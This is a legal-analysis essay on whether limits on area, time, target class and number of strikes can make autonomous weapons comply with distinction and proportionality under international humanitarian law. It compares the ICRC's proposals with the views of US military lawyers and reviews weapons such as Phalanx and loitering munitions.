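# Can limits on area, time and targets make an autonomous weapon comply with distinction and proportionality?

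## What must an attacker judge, and what does a limited autonomous weapon check?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. This definition comes from *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025 by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a mandate to promote the law of armed conflict. Usage varies, and Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what the term means.

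The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons is broad and includes some old ones. It covers mines, some ships' guns that shoot down incoming missiles, and the systems on some tanks that fire at incoming rockets. None of these needs artificial intelligence. The definition excludes missiles that lock on to a target a person has already picked and drones that are autonomous only in flight.

Militaries have mostly restricted autonomous weapons tightly. According to the ICRC's *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016), effective control over missile-defence systems seems to require confining them to a single task, certain kinds of target, and a given area and period, with a procedure for switching them off. Some missiles and torpedoes have more freedom. The crew fires them into an area, where on-board sensors and programming pick the target. Below, "limits" means preset restrictions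 on where, when, against what and how often an autonomous weapon may strike. Software can enforce limits reliably, but it is much less clear whether limits can make the resulting strikes lawful, because the law on attacks is framed in quite different terms.

### The law on attacks

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war fight, whatever their reasons for fighting. Its main treaty on attacks is *Additional Protocol I* (1977), which supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The duties that matter most here are distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack.

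Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Article 48 makes this a basic rule that applies "at all times". Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Article 51 also bans indiscriminate attacks, including any attack with a weapon that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective.

For objects, the attacker's judgement depends on what counts as a military objective. Article 52 sets two conditions, and an object must meet both. First, it must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Second, destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Lawyers call a tank or a military radar a military objective by nature. The ICRC's examples of objects that contribute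 through location, purpose or use are a hill, a hotel that temporarily houses troops, and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. The hotel no longer qualifies once the troops move out, even though the building has not changed.

If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 of the Protocol requires the attacker to treat that person as one. Article 52 sets a similar presumption for houses, schools and other objects that normally serve civilians.

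Article 41 of *Additional Protocol I* also protects some combatants by forbidding attacks on anyone who is hors de combat, meaning out of the fight. A person is hors de combat if they are in the enemy's power, clearly express an intention to surrender, or cannot defend themselves because they are unconscious, wounded or sick. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The rule covers anyone the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as hors de combat. Article 21 requires parties to respect and protect medical vehicles.

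According to the ICRC's online casebook, proportionality applies only after the attacker has found a lawful target. Article 51 of the Protocol bans an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The Protocol gives no common unit for measuring harm and advantage, and no figure at which harm becomes excessive. The attacker must also forecast both, and the forecasts depend on where and when the strike takes place.

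Article 57 requires attackers to take precautions that put distinction and proportionality into practice. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. They must also warn civilians where circumstances permit and, where several objectives offer a similar advantage, choose the one that endangers civilians least.

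Several of these duties fall expressly on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which means people. The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks in the process, but holds that a human must determine whether an attack is lawful and remains accountable for that decision. This follows fairly directly from the treaty's wording. The ICRC also argues that applying terms such as "military objective" and "combatant" requires judgments about context and value that can't be fully reduced to a formula. That claim is open to argument, at least for some kinds of target.

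### States outside the Protocol

As of June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey are not parties either. The treaty therefore does not impose these duties on several states with large or active armed forces.

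States that have not ratified the Protocol still owe most of these duties under customary international law, which consists of rules that states follow generally and consistently out of a sense of legal obligation. A customary rule binds states even if they have signed no treaty, except a state that objected persistently while the rule was forming. Henckaerts (2005), summarising an ICRC study of state practice, reported that states accept the Protocol's basic principles more widely than the ratification record would suggest. Henckaerts's *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law* sets out the study's rules, which include distinction (Rules 1 and 7), the two-part definition of a military objective (Rule 8), proportionality (Rule 14), precautions (Rules 15 to 21) and the ban on attacking people who are hors de combat (Rule 47). Rule 33 forbids attacks on peacekeepers and their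 equipment while they are entitled to civilian protection.

Customary law also covers more types of conflict than the treaty. The Protocol applies to international armed conflicts, but Henckaerts lists nearly all of these rules as binding in civil wars too. The exception is Rule 21, on choosing the least dangerous of several objectives, which is listed as only "arguably" applying there.

The United States accepts the principles of distinction and proportionality, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) lists both among the principles of the law of war. But no single authoritative document lists the other provisions of Additional Protocol I that it accepts as customary law, as *The Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities in Additional Protocol I* (2011) pointed out. The Bush administration also formally set out its concerns about the ICRC study.

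A state's position on customary law can change, as the US position on doubt about civilian status did. For decades the United States denied that customary international law contained any presumption of civilian status, but in July 2023 the Pentagon revised its manual to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. It described this as its view of customary law. James Schoettler, in the Lieber Institute's *The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual* (2024), calls the change a complete reversal, though he doubts whether the manual's drafters had authority to speak for the whole government.

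These disagreements matter little for judging limits, because every state that might field an autonomous weapon has to distinguish civilians from military targets, weigh civilian harm against military advantage, take precautions and spare those who are out of the fight.

### What the software tests before a strike

Activation is the moment after which the weapon needs no further human act to select and strike a target. Sensor readings then trigger the strike. The user has permitted a target class, which is a category of object such as armoured vehicles. The weapon carries a target profile, which is a pattern of sensor readings, and treats any object that matches it as a member of that class. The ICRC mentions sensors for heat, light, movement, shape, velocity, weight, sound and electromagnetic signals. A profile for one type of military vehicle might combine its shape, its infrared or radar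 signature, and its speed and direction.

Designs differ, but the logic of a limited weapon comes down to four tests.

1. Position. The user draws a geofence, a boundary in coordinates outside which the weapon may not strike, and the software stores it as a set of corner points. The weapon works out its own position from satellite navigation or motion sensors, estimates where the candidate target is from the direction and distance of the sensor contact, and tests whether that point falls inside the boundary. A careful designer pulls the boundary inwards by the size of the likely navigation error.
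2. Time. The software compares the clock with the start and end of the permitted window. The permitted area during the permitted time is the box. After the window closes the weapon may land, disarm or destroy itself, depending on the design, but it may not strike.
3. Sensor match. The software compares the current readings with the target profile and computes a score. A score above a preset threshold counts as a match. With a high threshold the weapon passes over more genuine members of the class, and with a low one it accepts more lookalikes.
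4. Strikes left. A counter starts at the number of strikes the user has allowed and drops by one each time. At zero the weapon is finished. A munition that blows itself up on impact has, of course, only one strike to count.

The weapon may strike only if all four tests come out true at once. Write p for the estimated position of the target, G for the area inside the geofence, t for the time, z for the sensor readings, s(z) for the match score, θ for the threshold and n for the strikes left. The condition is then:

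p ∈ G, and t_start ≤ t ≤ t_end, and s(z) ≥ θ, and n ≥ 1.

The four checks are not equally reliable. Clocks and counters rarely fail. The position check is only as reliable as the navigation signal, which an enemy may be jamming or faking. The sensor match is a statistical estimate with some error rate even in good conditions. Its score is also easy to misread because it measures how closely the readings resemble a pattern. A score of 0.95 does not mean a 95 per cent chance that the object is a lawful target. The legal rule on doubt concerns the status of a person or object, which can remain very doubtful even when the score is high.

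### The gap

Even if all four tests work perfectly, they use only coordinates, a time, sensor readings and a count. Distinction and proportionality depend on the status of the object and of the people in it, what those people intend, who else is nearby and how much military advantage the strike is expected to bring.

The outcome of the tests depends only on p, t, z and n, so any two scenes that agree on those four quantities produce the same outcome, even if they differ in other ways. If an attacker may lawfully strike in one scene but not in the other, no choice of limits will allow the lawful strike and prevent the unlawful one. A smaller geofence or a stricter threshold will exclude both scenes or neither.

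Article 41 does not protect a tank crew on its way to fight. It would protect the crew if their unit's commander had just surrendered to the attackers by radio and they were driving to the agreed assembly point. The tank's hull, engine heat, speed and coordinates could be identical in both cases, on the same road at the same minute.

The weapon's tests can also rule out lawful attacks. A tank fifty metres beyond the geofence may be a lawful target, but the weapon will not attack it. The attacker misses an opportunity but breaks no law. The legal problem arises only when the tests permit an attack that the law prohibits.

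The law does not forbid artillery, even though a shell checks nothing after it leaves the barrel, so a blind interval between the last human look and the impact is not unlawful in itself. But the ICRC stresses that the user of most other weapons applies force to a specific target at a specific time and place. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose which object will trigger the strike, and probably will not know. A gunner's assessment is about a particular target and has little time to become outdated, while the assessment for an autonomous weapon has to cover anything the weapon might encounter.

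Limits are still legally relevant despite this gap. Before activating the weapon, someone who knows the area can use where and when a strike could happen to judge who is likely to be there. The software enforces the boundary, but it doesn't make that judgment or record why anyone thought it safe to draw the boundary there.

### A munition, a box and half an hour

A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. Suppose its user allows it one strike on an armoured vehicle, within an area of 4 by 5 kilometres and within 30 minutes.

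The box covers 20 square kilometres. A vehicle averaging 40 kilometres an hour travels 20 kilometres in that half-hour, so one that was far outside the box at activation can be in the middle of it when the munition finds it, and one that the user spotted beforehand can have left. The user knows that the munition will hit at most one vehicle, but cannot know which one, where or in which minute.

This is a relatively easy case for limits. The time window is short, the weapon strikes only once, and its targets, enemy tanks and armoured personnel carriers, are military objectives by nature. The ICRC regards the contribution of such objects to the fighting as less variable than that of other objects. Even so, each of the following events would make the strike unlawful while all four tests were still satisfied.

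| What happens in the box | Why the tests still pass | What stands in the way of a lawful strike |
|---|---|---|
| The unit surrenders by radio and the crew drives to the assembly point | Hull, heat and movement are unchanged | The crew is hors de combat (Article 41) |
| An earlier blast has left the whole crew unconscious, with the engine running | The hull is intact and warm | The crew is hors de combat (Article 41) |
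| The vehicle is an armoured ambulance | It has the same hull as a troop carrier | Medical vehicles are protected (Article 21) |
| The vehicle belongs to UN peacekeepers who are taking no part in the fighting | The profile describes a type of vehicle, whoever owns it | Peacekeepers have civilian protection (customary Rule 33) |
| Fleeing civilians are driving a carrier that soldiers abandoned | The profile contains nothing about passengers | The people aboard are civilians, and the carrier no longer contributes to military action (Articles 51 and 52) |
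| The crew has abandoned a tank that is damaged beyond use | The wreck keeps its shape and, for a while, its heat | Destroying it offers no definite military advantage (Article 52) |
| A bus full of evacuees stops beside an enemy tank | The sensors match the tank, and no test concerns the bus | The expected civilian harm is now excessive (Article 51) |
| Families are sheltering near a tank that blocks a crossing, and the attackers get across elsewhere | Nothing at the scene has changed | The advantage has shrunk, and the same civilian harm is now excessive (Article 51) |

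The ambulance and the peacekeepers' vehicle could have been in the box from the start, and better information before activation might have revealed them. Most of the other events can arise during the half-hour. In the last row, the change can happen outside the box. The families and the tank stay where they were, but a success at the crossing several kilometres away changes the military advantage of the strike. Better sensors on the munition might detect the bus, but it is hard to see how they would detect what happened at the crossing.

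Here, a strike is "unlawful" if a person who knew all the facts at that moment would have to hold fire. This does not settle whether the munition's user broke the law, because proportionality depends on the harm an attacker could expect, and Article 41 on what an attacker recognised or should have recognised. A commander who had no reason to expect a bus is therefore in a different legal position from one who activated the munition over a known evacuation route. But when nobody is supervising an autonomous weapon, activation is the last point at which anyone can judge the expected harm and act on that judgment. This may be up to 30 minutes before the strike, with no particular vehicle in view.

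## What does the ICRC say limits on time, area and targets can do?

The ICRC does not want to ban all autonomous weapons, its representative Gisel said in August 2026, according to Al-Monitor (2026). It thinks that people can use some of them lawfully, and that limits on area, time and targets do much to make this possible. Its case includes both its reading of the law that already binds armed forces and a proposal for new rules that go further, which it wants states to adopt.

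### The position of May 2021

From 2015 the ICRC urged states to agree on limits for autonomous weapons, but it left open whether these should be binding rules, policy standards or shared practice. On 12 May 2021 it came out in favour of binding rules. The ICRC (2021) proposed that states prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon outright:

- unpredictable weapons, whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain
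- weapons designed or used to apply force against people.

It proposed that states regulate all the others through a combination of four kinds of restriction:

- limits on the types of target, such as allowing only military objectives by nature
- limits on how long, over how large an area and on what scale the weapon operates
- limits on the situations of use, such as allowing the weapon only where no civilians or civilian objects are present
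- requirements for human supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

The four restrictions follow what armed forces were already doing. Most autonomous weapons in service at the time operated for short periods, in places without civilians, against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships. An operator watched almost all of them in real time. Three months later, the ICRC's *Statement of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2021) described the proposals as in line with current practice, but not as ready-made treaty text. This practice shows that armed forces can operate under such limits. It is weaker evidence about newer weapons, because a loitering munition over farmland may encounter many civilians, while a gun defending a warship far out at sea will encounter few whatever its settings.

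The ICRC's wording has changed since 2021. At first, it gave military objectives by nature only as an example of a target limit. By March 2024, in its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, they had become the only targets it would permit. The submission used milder wording on civilians, referring to avoiding "concentrations" of them, but in its legal paper of October 2025 the ICRC would confine use to situations where no civilians are present. The ICRC became more flexible on supervision. In both later texts, it calls for supervision "to the maximum extent feasible" and, where that is not feasible, accepts a weapon that can destroy or neutralise itself.

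In August 2026, the ICRC was still urging states to add two limits to a UN draft: the ban on targeting people and the restriction of targets to military objectives by nature (*Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026).

### The test of all possible strikes

The ICRC gives its fullest legal reasoning for these proposals in a legal paper of October 2025, which it reissued in December 2025 with an executive summary. The argument is roughly as follows.

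1. Only a human can make the legal assessment of an attack.
2. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when or where.
3. The user must therefore make the assessment at activation, and it must cover every strike the weapon might make.
4. Nobody can make such an assessment unless limits keep the possibilities few.

States disagree about how much the first step rules out. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023) reviewed the views of states and experts and found little dispute that commanders may rely on autonomous functions to some extent. The disagreement was over whether a human judgement stays valid only if made reasonably close in time to the use of force.

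The second step is less controversial, at least as a description. The United States (2020), which defends some uses of these weapons, includes among those uses a weapon that engages specific targets the operator "did not know of" at activation. But Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that target selection in military doctrine is a process of several stages that narrows a pool of candidates, rather than a single choice. If so, a user who draws a geofence and picks a target class has already done part of the selecting. This blurs the ICRC's contrast between targets that a person chooses and targets that a person does not. The user still does not know which vehicle the weapon will hit or who will be standing next to it, and the third step depends on that ignorance.

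The third step contains the test itself. According to the ICRC, users must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will comply with the law, "whoever or whatever may trigger such strikes", throughout the area and the period in which the weapon is active. In the notation used above for the weapon's own checks, the user may activate the weapon only if:

for every p ∈ G, every t from t_start to t_end, and every o ∈ M: L(o, p, t).

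G is the geofenced area, and M is the set of objects that could match the target profile. L(o, p, t) means that a strike on object o, at place p and time t, would be lawful. The formula means that a strike would be lawful for every place, time and object within the limits.

The weapon's software checks one actual object against the limits at the moment of the strike. Before the weapon is active, the ICRC's test requires a person to answer a legal question about every object that could pass those checks. The limits only determine how many cases that person must consider.

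The test covers every case, so one bad case is enough to fail it. Suppose that 19 of the 20 square kilometres in the loitering munition's box are empty fields and the last contains a crowded village where a strike on a tank would cause excessive harm. If a tank could foreseeably be in the village, the user has to redraw the geofence to exclude the village or not activate the munition, even though the rest of the box is empty. If an evacuation convoy is due on the only road after 20 minutes, the time window has to close before then.

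Tightening a limit can't make a weapon that complies with distinction and proportionality stop complying, because it only removes cases the weapon could face. But it doesn't guarantee compliance. A weapon limited to an area of 100 metres by 100 metres still fails if that area contains a tank parked against an occupied school. A small area and a short duration help mainly because the user can find out what is in the area and expect it to stay much the same. The ICRC gave similar reasons for these limits in 2021, saying that they give users enough awareness of the situation to anticipate the effects of an attack and leave less time for circumstances to change.

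The target limit works less directly, because the set M contains whatever could trigger the sensors, including lookalikes outside the permitted class. If a user activated a weapon against enemy troop carriers in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it, the ICRC would call the attack indiscriminate. It would also call the attack indiscriminate if the user did not know what else might trigger the weapon.

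The formula does not include the number of permitted strikes. A munition that can strike only once could still hit any object in the box, so its user has as many possible first strikes to assess as the user of a weapon that can strike ten times. A cap on strikes limits the total damage if the assessment was wrong. It also removes the cases that earlier strikes create, such as a second strike on a vehicle whose occupants are by then treating people wounded in the first.

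If L(o, p, t) were taken literally, no weapon aimed at a crewed vehicle could pass, because a crew might surrender at any moment. The ICRC avoids this result by asking users to account for "reasonably foreseeable" changes between activation and the strike, and in 2021 it spoke of users being "reasonably certain" that the attack would comply. L(o, p, t) should therefore be read as a judgement about foreseeable circumstances, which can be reasonable and still turn out to be mistaken. How much doubt the law tolerates is unsettled. SIPRI found general agreement that the law does not require absolute certainty, and noted that it sets no maximum failure rate for a weapon. But the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol says commanders should seek more information even if their doubt about a target is slight.

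A user needs to know a good deal to pass the test. Participants in a workshop that SIPRI held in Stockholm in November 2022 thought a user should know which categories of people or objects the weapon could strike, what would influence whether and when it struck, and what in the environment could affect how it functions. They thought the user should also know how and when it is possible to intervene, what affects whether the attack is lawful, and how likely the weapon is to malfunction or misidentify a target. Several participants doubted that the law could require users to understand in depth how the weapon was programmed.

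The formula also helps explain the two bans. With an unpredictable weapon, the user does not know what to put in M, so cannot begin the assessment, however tight the limits are. The ICRC compares using such a weapon to firing blind, and thinks weapons are likely to be unpredictable if their machine-learning software can change how they function after activation. With a weapon that targets people, the problem is L, because a person can go from being a lawful target to being protected within seconds. The ICRC doubts that tighter limits would solve either problem, and it also has an ethical objection to targeting people that no limit could meet.

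### What counts as one attack, and when it begins

The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions mostly apply to "attacks", which Article 49 of the Protocol defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". It is usually clear when an attack with a rifle happens, but an autonomous weapon may be active for half an hour before it strikes, and may then strike several times. Whether this counts as one attack or several matters because each new attack calls for a new legal assessment and new precautions.

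The Asser Institute (2024), a research institute in The Hague, illustrates the problem with an example from its researcher Jonathan Kwik. At noon a commander activates an autonomous weapon, which fires seven shots at four tanks in a platoon. At three o'clock the commander activates it again, against four tanks guarding a city's main routes, and it fires six shots. Counting every shot gives 13 attacks, counting every tank gives 8, and counting activations gives 2.

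Kwik's *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024) argues against counting either every shot or every activation as one attack. Under the first approach, every shot would need its own human assessment, so the law would rule out autonomous weapons entirely. Under the second, one assessment could cover a great deal of autonomous activity. Kwik would instead group strikes that are close together in time and space. This gives five attacks in the example, presumably because the platoon's tanks were near one another and the tanks on the city's routes were not.

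States have not settled what counts as an attack. SIPRI quotes a 2019 submission in which the United States suggested that a single firing might be only part of an attack, and that "the mere activation of a weapon system" might not be an attack at all. Some participants in SIPRI's workshop held that every shot is an attack. SIPRI says an attack could arguably start as early as when the activated weapon begins comparing sensor data with its target profile, or as late as when it applies force.

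The ICRC acknowledges these differences and proposes that each time the weapon selects and engages a particular person or object, this counts as a separate attack, even if the engagement involves several strikes at once. It also proposes that each of these attacks begins when the weapon is activated. In Kwik's example, this would probably mean eight attacks, four of them beginning at noon.

The test of all possible strikes follows from this combination. Each engagement is its own attack, so each must be lawful by itself, and all of them begin at activation, so the user must assess them then. If the whole deployment were one attack, the user could weigh it as a whole, and a strike on the wrong vehicle might count as a mishap within a lawful attack. If each attack began only at the strike, the assessment would be due when no human is making one. Either the weapon would then be unlawful, or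 its software's checks would have to count as the assessment.

The ICRC gives two reasons for applying the rules on attacks from the moment an autonomous weapon is activated. The first is that humans must make the legal assessment and can make it only before the weapon takes over. This will not persuade anyone who denies that a human has to make it. The second is a precedent. In 1996 states amended the mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons. From the moment someone lays a mine, the amended protocol applies several rules that normally govern attacks. The comparison is fair because a mine is a crude autonomous weapon, but a sceptic could reply that states needed a special rule because the general law did not already require this.

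When the attack begins also affects how long the user is bound by the Article 57 duty to call off an unlawful attack. If it begins at activation, the duty applies throughout the munition's half-hour in the air. If it begins at the strike, the user has almost no time to act on that duty. The user would still have to take constant care to spare civilians, since that requirement covers military operations generally, but it is much less specific than the duty to call off an attack.

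### Why limits are not enough

In effect, the ICRC views limits as necessary but not sufficient, though it does not use that phrase. It writes that assessing all possible strikes in advance is "possible only if strict constraints are imposed". It also holds that building technical safeguards into a weapon, such as a self-deactivation mechanism or a fuse that depends on a sensor, "does not in and of itself" discharge the attacker's duty of precautions. A timer that shuts the weapon down is a self-deactivation mechanism, and the same reasoning applies to geofences set in software, which the ICRC does not mention here.

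That reasoning starts from the fact that people take precautions, and do so using up-to-date information. Commanders have to gather information until the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. The ICRC adds that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own, and a geofence and a time window amount to such instructions. A user who has a reconnaissance drone free to watch the road may well have to use it, however accurately the munition stays within its boundary.

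An attacker also cannot excuse a failure to warn civilians or halt an attack by saying that an autonomous weapon makes warnings impossible or acts too fast for anyone to intervene. If another available weapon would have allowed a warning or a last-minute halt and so reduced the harm, the rules on precautions may require the attacker to use that one. When choosing between autonomous weapons, the attacker may have to use the one that a person can quickly switch off.

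Germany is more permissive than the ICRC, according to SIPRI. It has argued that precautions do not necessarily require human intervention, provided that users have "sufficient assurance" that the weapon will act foreseeably and within the law, and that a weapon may lawfully deactivate itself. This is still close to the ICRC's view, because someone has to reach that assurance before activation. The two differ mainly over what happens after activation, when the ICRC wants a person to be able to intervene wherever feasible and treats self-destruction or self-neutralisation as the fallback. Some participants in SIPRI's workshop went further than either and denied that built-in fail-safes are precautions. They saw them as characteristics of a weapon that a commander considers when choosing it, which implies that a weapon without them is not automatically unlawful.

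Even a predictable weapon that strikes only objects leaves what the ICRC calls "residual challenges", because its user knows less about the eventual attack than the user of an ordinary weapon would. The ICRC therefore adds three demands to the limits on area, time, number of strikes and target class. First, no civilians or civilian objects may be present, which removes most of the ways a strike could harm them by mistake or as a side effect. Second, a human must supervise effectively, as far as feasible, to respond to events not foreseen at activation. Third, users may not target people with the weapon.

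These demands are proposals for a treaty, and the ICRC does not claim that existing law already contains all of them. Its 2024 submission accepts that current obligations require control over the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but "do not necessarily demand direct human control over the weapon system itself" at every stage. On this reading, a commander who made a careful and well-informed assessment before activating an unsupervised weapon in an area with a few civilians might break no existing rule, but would breach the treaty the ICRC wants.

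The ICRC uses the history of landmines to argue for going further. States first tried to make landmines acceptable through limits, and their 1996 rules included fencing, monitoring and restrictions on how long mines could stay active. A year later most states concluded that this was not enough for mines triggered by people and agreed to ban those, but not anti-vehicle mines. The parallel supports the ICRC's distinction between targeting people and targeting objects. It is weaker evidence about time limits, because a mine can remain dangerous for years, while the munition in the example is finished within half an hour.

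The Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) is a more encouraging precedent for limits. It exempts weapons from its ban if, among other conditions, they contain fewer than ten submunitions, each of which can detect and engage a single target object and has electronic mechanisms to destroy and deactivate itself. States were therefore willing to exempt weapons from a ban based on their technical features. Anyone who fires an exempt weapon must still comply with the general rules on attacks.

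## When can limits be enough by themselves?

Several military lawyers and the United States have argued, contrary to the ICRC, that a commander can make the full judgement the law requires by limiting where, when and against what the weapon is used, provided the place is suitable. They accept that a person must make that judgement.

### The judgement at launch

Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), who both taught at the US Naval War College, set out this view at length in *Out of the Loop*. They were replying to the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch, which had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and objected that a robot cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Schmitt and Thurnher largely agreed that machines would not soon be able to do this, but did not think the objection was decisive, because people would still do the weighing, only earlier.

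In Schmitt and Thurnher's account, people make decisions at two points. A programmer or operator first turns a judgement into numbers, such as the level of doubt at which the weapon must hold fire. A commander then decides whether to order the weapon, with those numbers set, into a particular place. They call this order the "decisive juncture". After launch, the weapon checks only whether it has to stop. Schmitt and Thurnher compare its thresholds to rules of engagement, the orders on when soldiers may open fire, which are often stricter than the law.

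The legal question is then whether the commander's order was reasonable. Schmitt and Thurnher would ask how many of the relevant variables the weapon could evaluate and how accurately, how quickly the surroundings were changing, and whether the preset values suited the place. They would not require certainty, which nobody requires of a pilot either. Article 57 requires "feasible" precautions, which the United Kingdom, for example, takes to mean those that are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones.

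Schmitt and Thurnher argue that a weapon that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier still has lawful uses, because some battlefields contain no civilians. They give the examples of a tank formation in a remote desert and warships on the high seas, far from shipping routes. Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War were too inaccurate to fire lawfully at a city, but Iraq could have fired them lawfully at troops in open desert. An autonomous weapon that cannot recognize civilians needs a geofence or a short range to keep it in the empty area. Schmitt and Thurnher add, more tentatively, that it also needs a time limit, since few areas stay free of civilians indefinitely.

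William Boothby (2012), a former deputy director of legal services in the Royal Air Force, reached a similar conclusion more cautiously in *Some Legal Challenges Posed by Remote Attack*. He argues that every precaution in Article 57 still applies when no human is on the scene, and that the absence of a human is no excuse for calling precautions infeasible. But planners may be able to take them before the mission starts. They can estimate the expected civilian harm from pattern-of-life data, which are records of when and how people move through an area. They also know the target class, so they can estimate the military advantage of destroying a target of that kind.

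Boothby thinks this works best over desert, remote steppe or remote sea, and that it may work in less remote places if the data clearly show that civilians will stay away. Planners can't predict civilian harm in a crowded city with "acceptable assurance", so launching the mission there would breach Article 57. He confines the argument to objects that are military in themselves and easy for a machine to recognise. As of 2012 he ruled out autonomous attacks on people.

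The United States has applied much the same reasoning to specific weapons. In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), it told the UN expert group on autonomous weapons that a weapon that does what commanders intend can carry out their intention to obey the law. Its next paper, *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), applies this to a weapon whose user does not know the target in advance. According to that paper, the user meets the duty of distinction by intending to hit only military objectives and having a weapon reliable enough to do so. The user meets the duty of proportionality by judging, in good faith and on the available information, that the risk to civilians from activating the weapon is not excessive. The user must also take other feasible precautions, such as warnings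 and monitoring.

The paper also suggests that a weapon that picks out enemy forces as they enter an area might endanger civilians less than a minefield or an artillery barrage would. In that case, using the weapon could itself be a precaution.

Some states still hold this position. In 2024 the United States repeated that existing law already provides the framework for these weapons. It pointed to the *Draft Articles on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023), which build on existing law and which it had proposed with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. By 2025 Czechia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had joined the sponsors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

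Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the ICRC, answers in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising Human Control* that human input at earlier phases "cannot substitute" for control at the point of use. This is a good objection to relying on the programmer, who may have set the thresholds years earlier without knowing where the weapon would be used. It is weaker against relying on the commander, as Schmitt and Thurnher do, because ordering a launch over a known area at a known hour is already a use of the weapon. The remaining dispute is whether that order can cover a strike on something the commander has never seen.

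### Four kinds of weapon already in use

The best-known case is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended warships since 1980. According to Sari, more than twenty states besides the United States have adopted it. It searches for threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks whether it hit, without the operator. The crew can preset criteria such as speed and altitude. Its targets are limited to incoming missiles, its area to the gun's range, and its time to however long the crew leaves it in automatic mode.

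The legal assessment is easy because a missile has nobody aboard, it cannot surrender, and destroying it offers a military advantage until it hits or misses. If nothing civilian near the ship flies like an anti-ship missile, and nobody is in the path of the gun's stray rounds, then every possible strike is lawful, regardless of which missile triggers it or when.

That condition does not hold everywhere at sea. In 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers had correctly shown it climbing. Schmitt and Thurnher reasonably cite the case as evidence that a human decision is not always safer than a machine's. It also shows how easily a commander can be wrong about the surroundings, because civilian aircraft can be overhead even when there are no civilians on the water around a warship.

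Active protection systems defend vehicles as the Phalanx defends ships, by firing at incoming rockets and missiles. They strike only projectiles, and only near the vehicle, so distinction is again easy. But vehicles go where people live, and an interception can hurt bystanders. The United States gives the example of a system whose rounds self-destruct in flight if they miss, which could let a commander judge that the risk to civilians is minimal. The limits are enough only if no civilians are close enough for an interception to harm them, or so few are that the expected harm is not excessive. A crew on an open road can see whether this is true, but on a crowded street it may well be false, even with the same weapon and the same limits.

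Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar signals. In the simplest American example, an operator has already found an enemy air-defence system, and the missile identifies its emissions by comparing them with a stored library of signals. Other weapons, such as Israel's Harpy loitering munition, can search for a radar that nobody has spotted. Their limits are the list of permitted signals, the search area and the time the munition can stay in the air.

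Limits alone are more likely to be enough for radars than for tanks. A military radar that is transmitting is in use, so detecting its signal is some evidence that it is contributing to the fighting at that moment. An abandoned radar usually goes silent and drops out of the target class, whereas an abandoned tank still looks like a tank. But the signal doesn't show what is next to the antenna. For every possible strike to be lawful, the enemy's radars must be well away from civilians throughout the search area, and the weapon's stored library of signals must reliably separate them from the radars of airports and merchant ships.

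At sea, some torpedoes search for a target and naval mines wait for one. *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict* (Anderson, Reisner and Waxman, 2014) counts undersea mines, which had crude triggers, among the early autonomous weapons. A modern target profile can be much more specific. The ICRC itself says that a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon that looks for the sonar signature, shape and direction of travel of a type of enemy submarine. It contrasts this with a weapon that looks for utility trucks carrying soldiers, which similar trucks full of fleeing civilians could easily trigger. The strikes at sea are lawful because no ship in the area other than an enemy warship could match the profile or be close enough to be harmed.

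The main problem with the encapsulated torpedo is how long it waits underwater in its capsule before it attacks. The ICRC noted in 2016 that users can rarely contact such a weapon to switch it off, because communicating through water is difficult. Its lawfulness therefore depends on other ships staying away for as long as it lies there. The United States lists warnings, monitoring, and mechanisms that destroy or neutralise the mine as the usual ways to reduce the danger from naval mines.

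Each of these weapons is lawful because of both its limits and one fact about its surroundings. The limits determine which strikes are possible, and the fact makes all of those strikes lawful. Defina's article distinguishes controls on the weapon, such as a geofence or a timer, from controls on the environment, such as keeping civilians out, and from supervision by an operator. Existing systems usually have all three, so their record is weak evidence about whether a geofence and a timer are enough by themselves.

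### Shells, cruise missiles and mines

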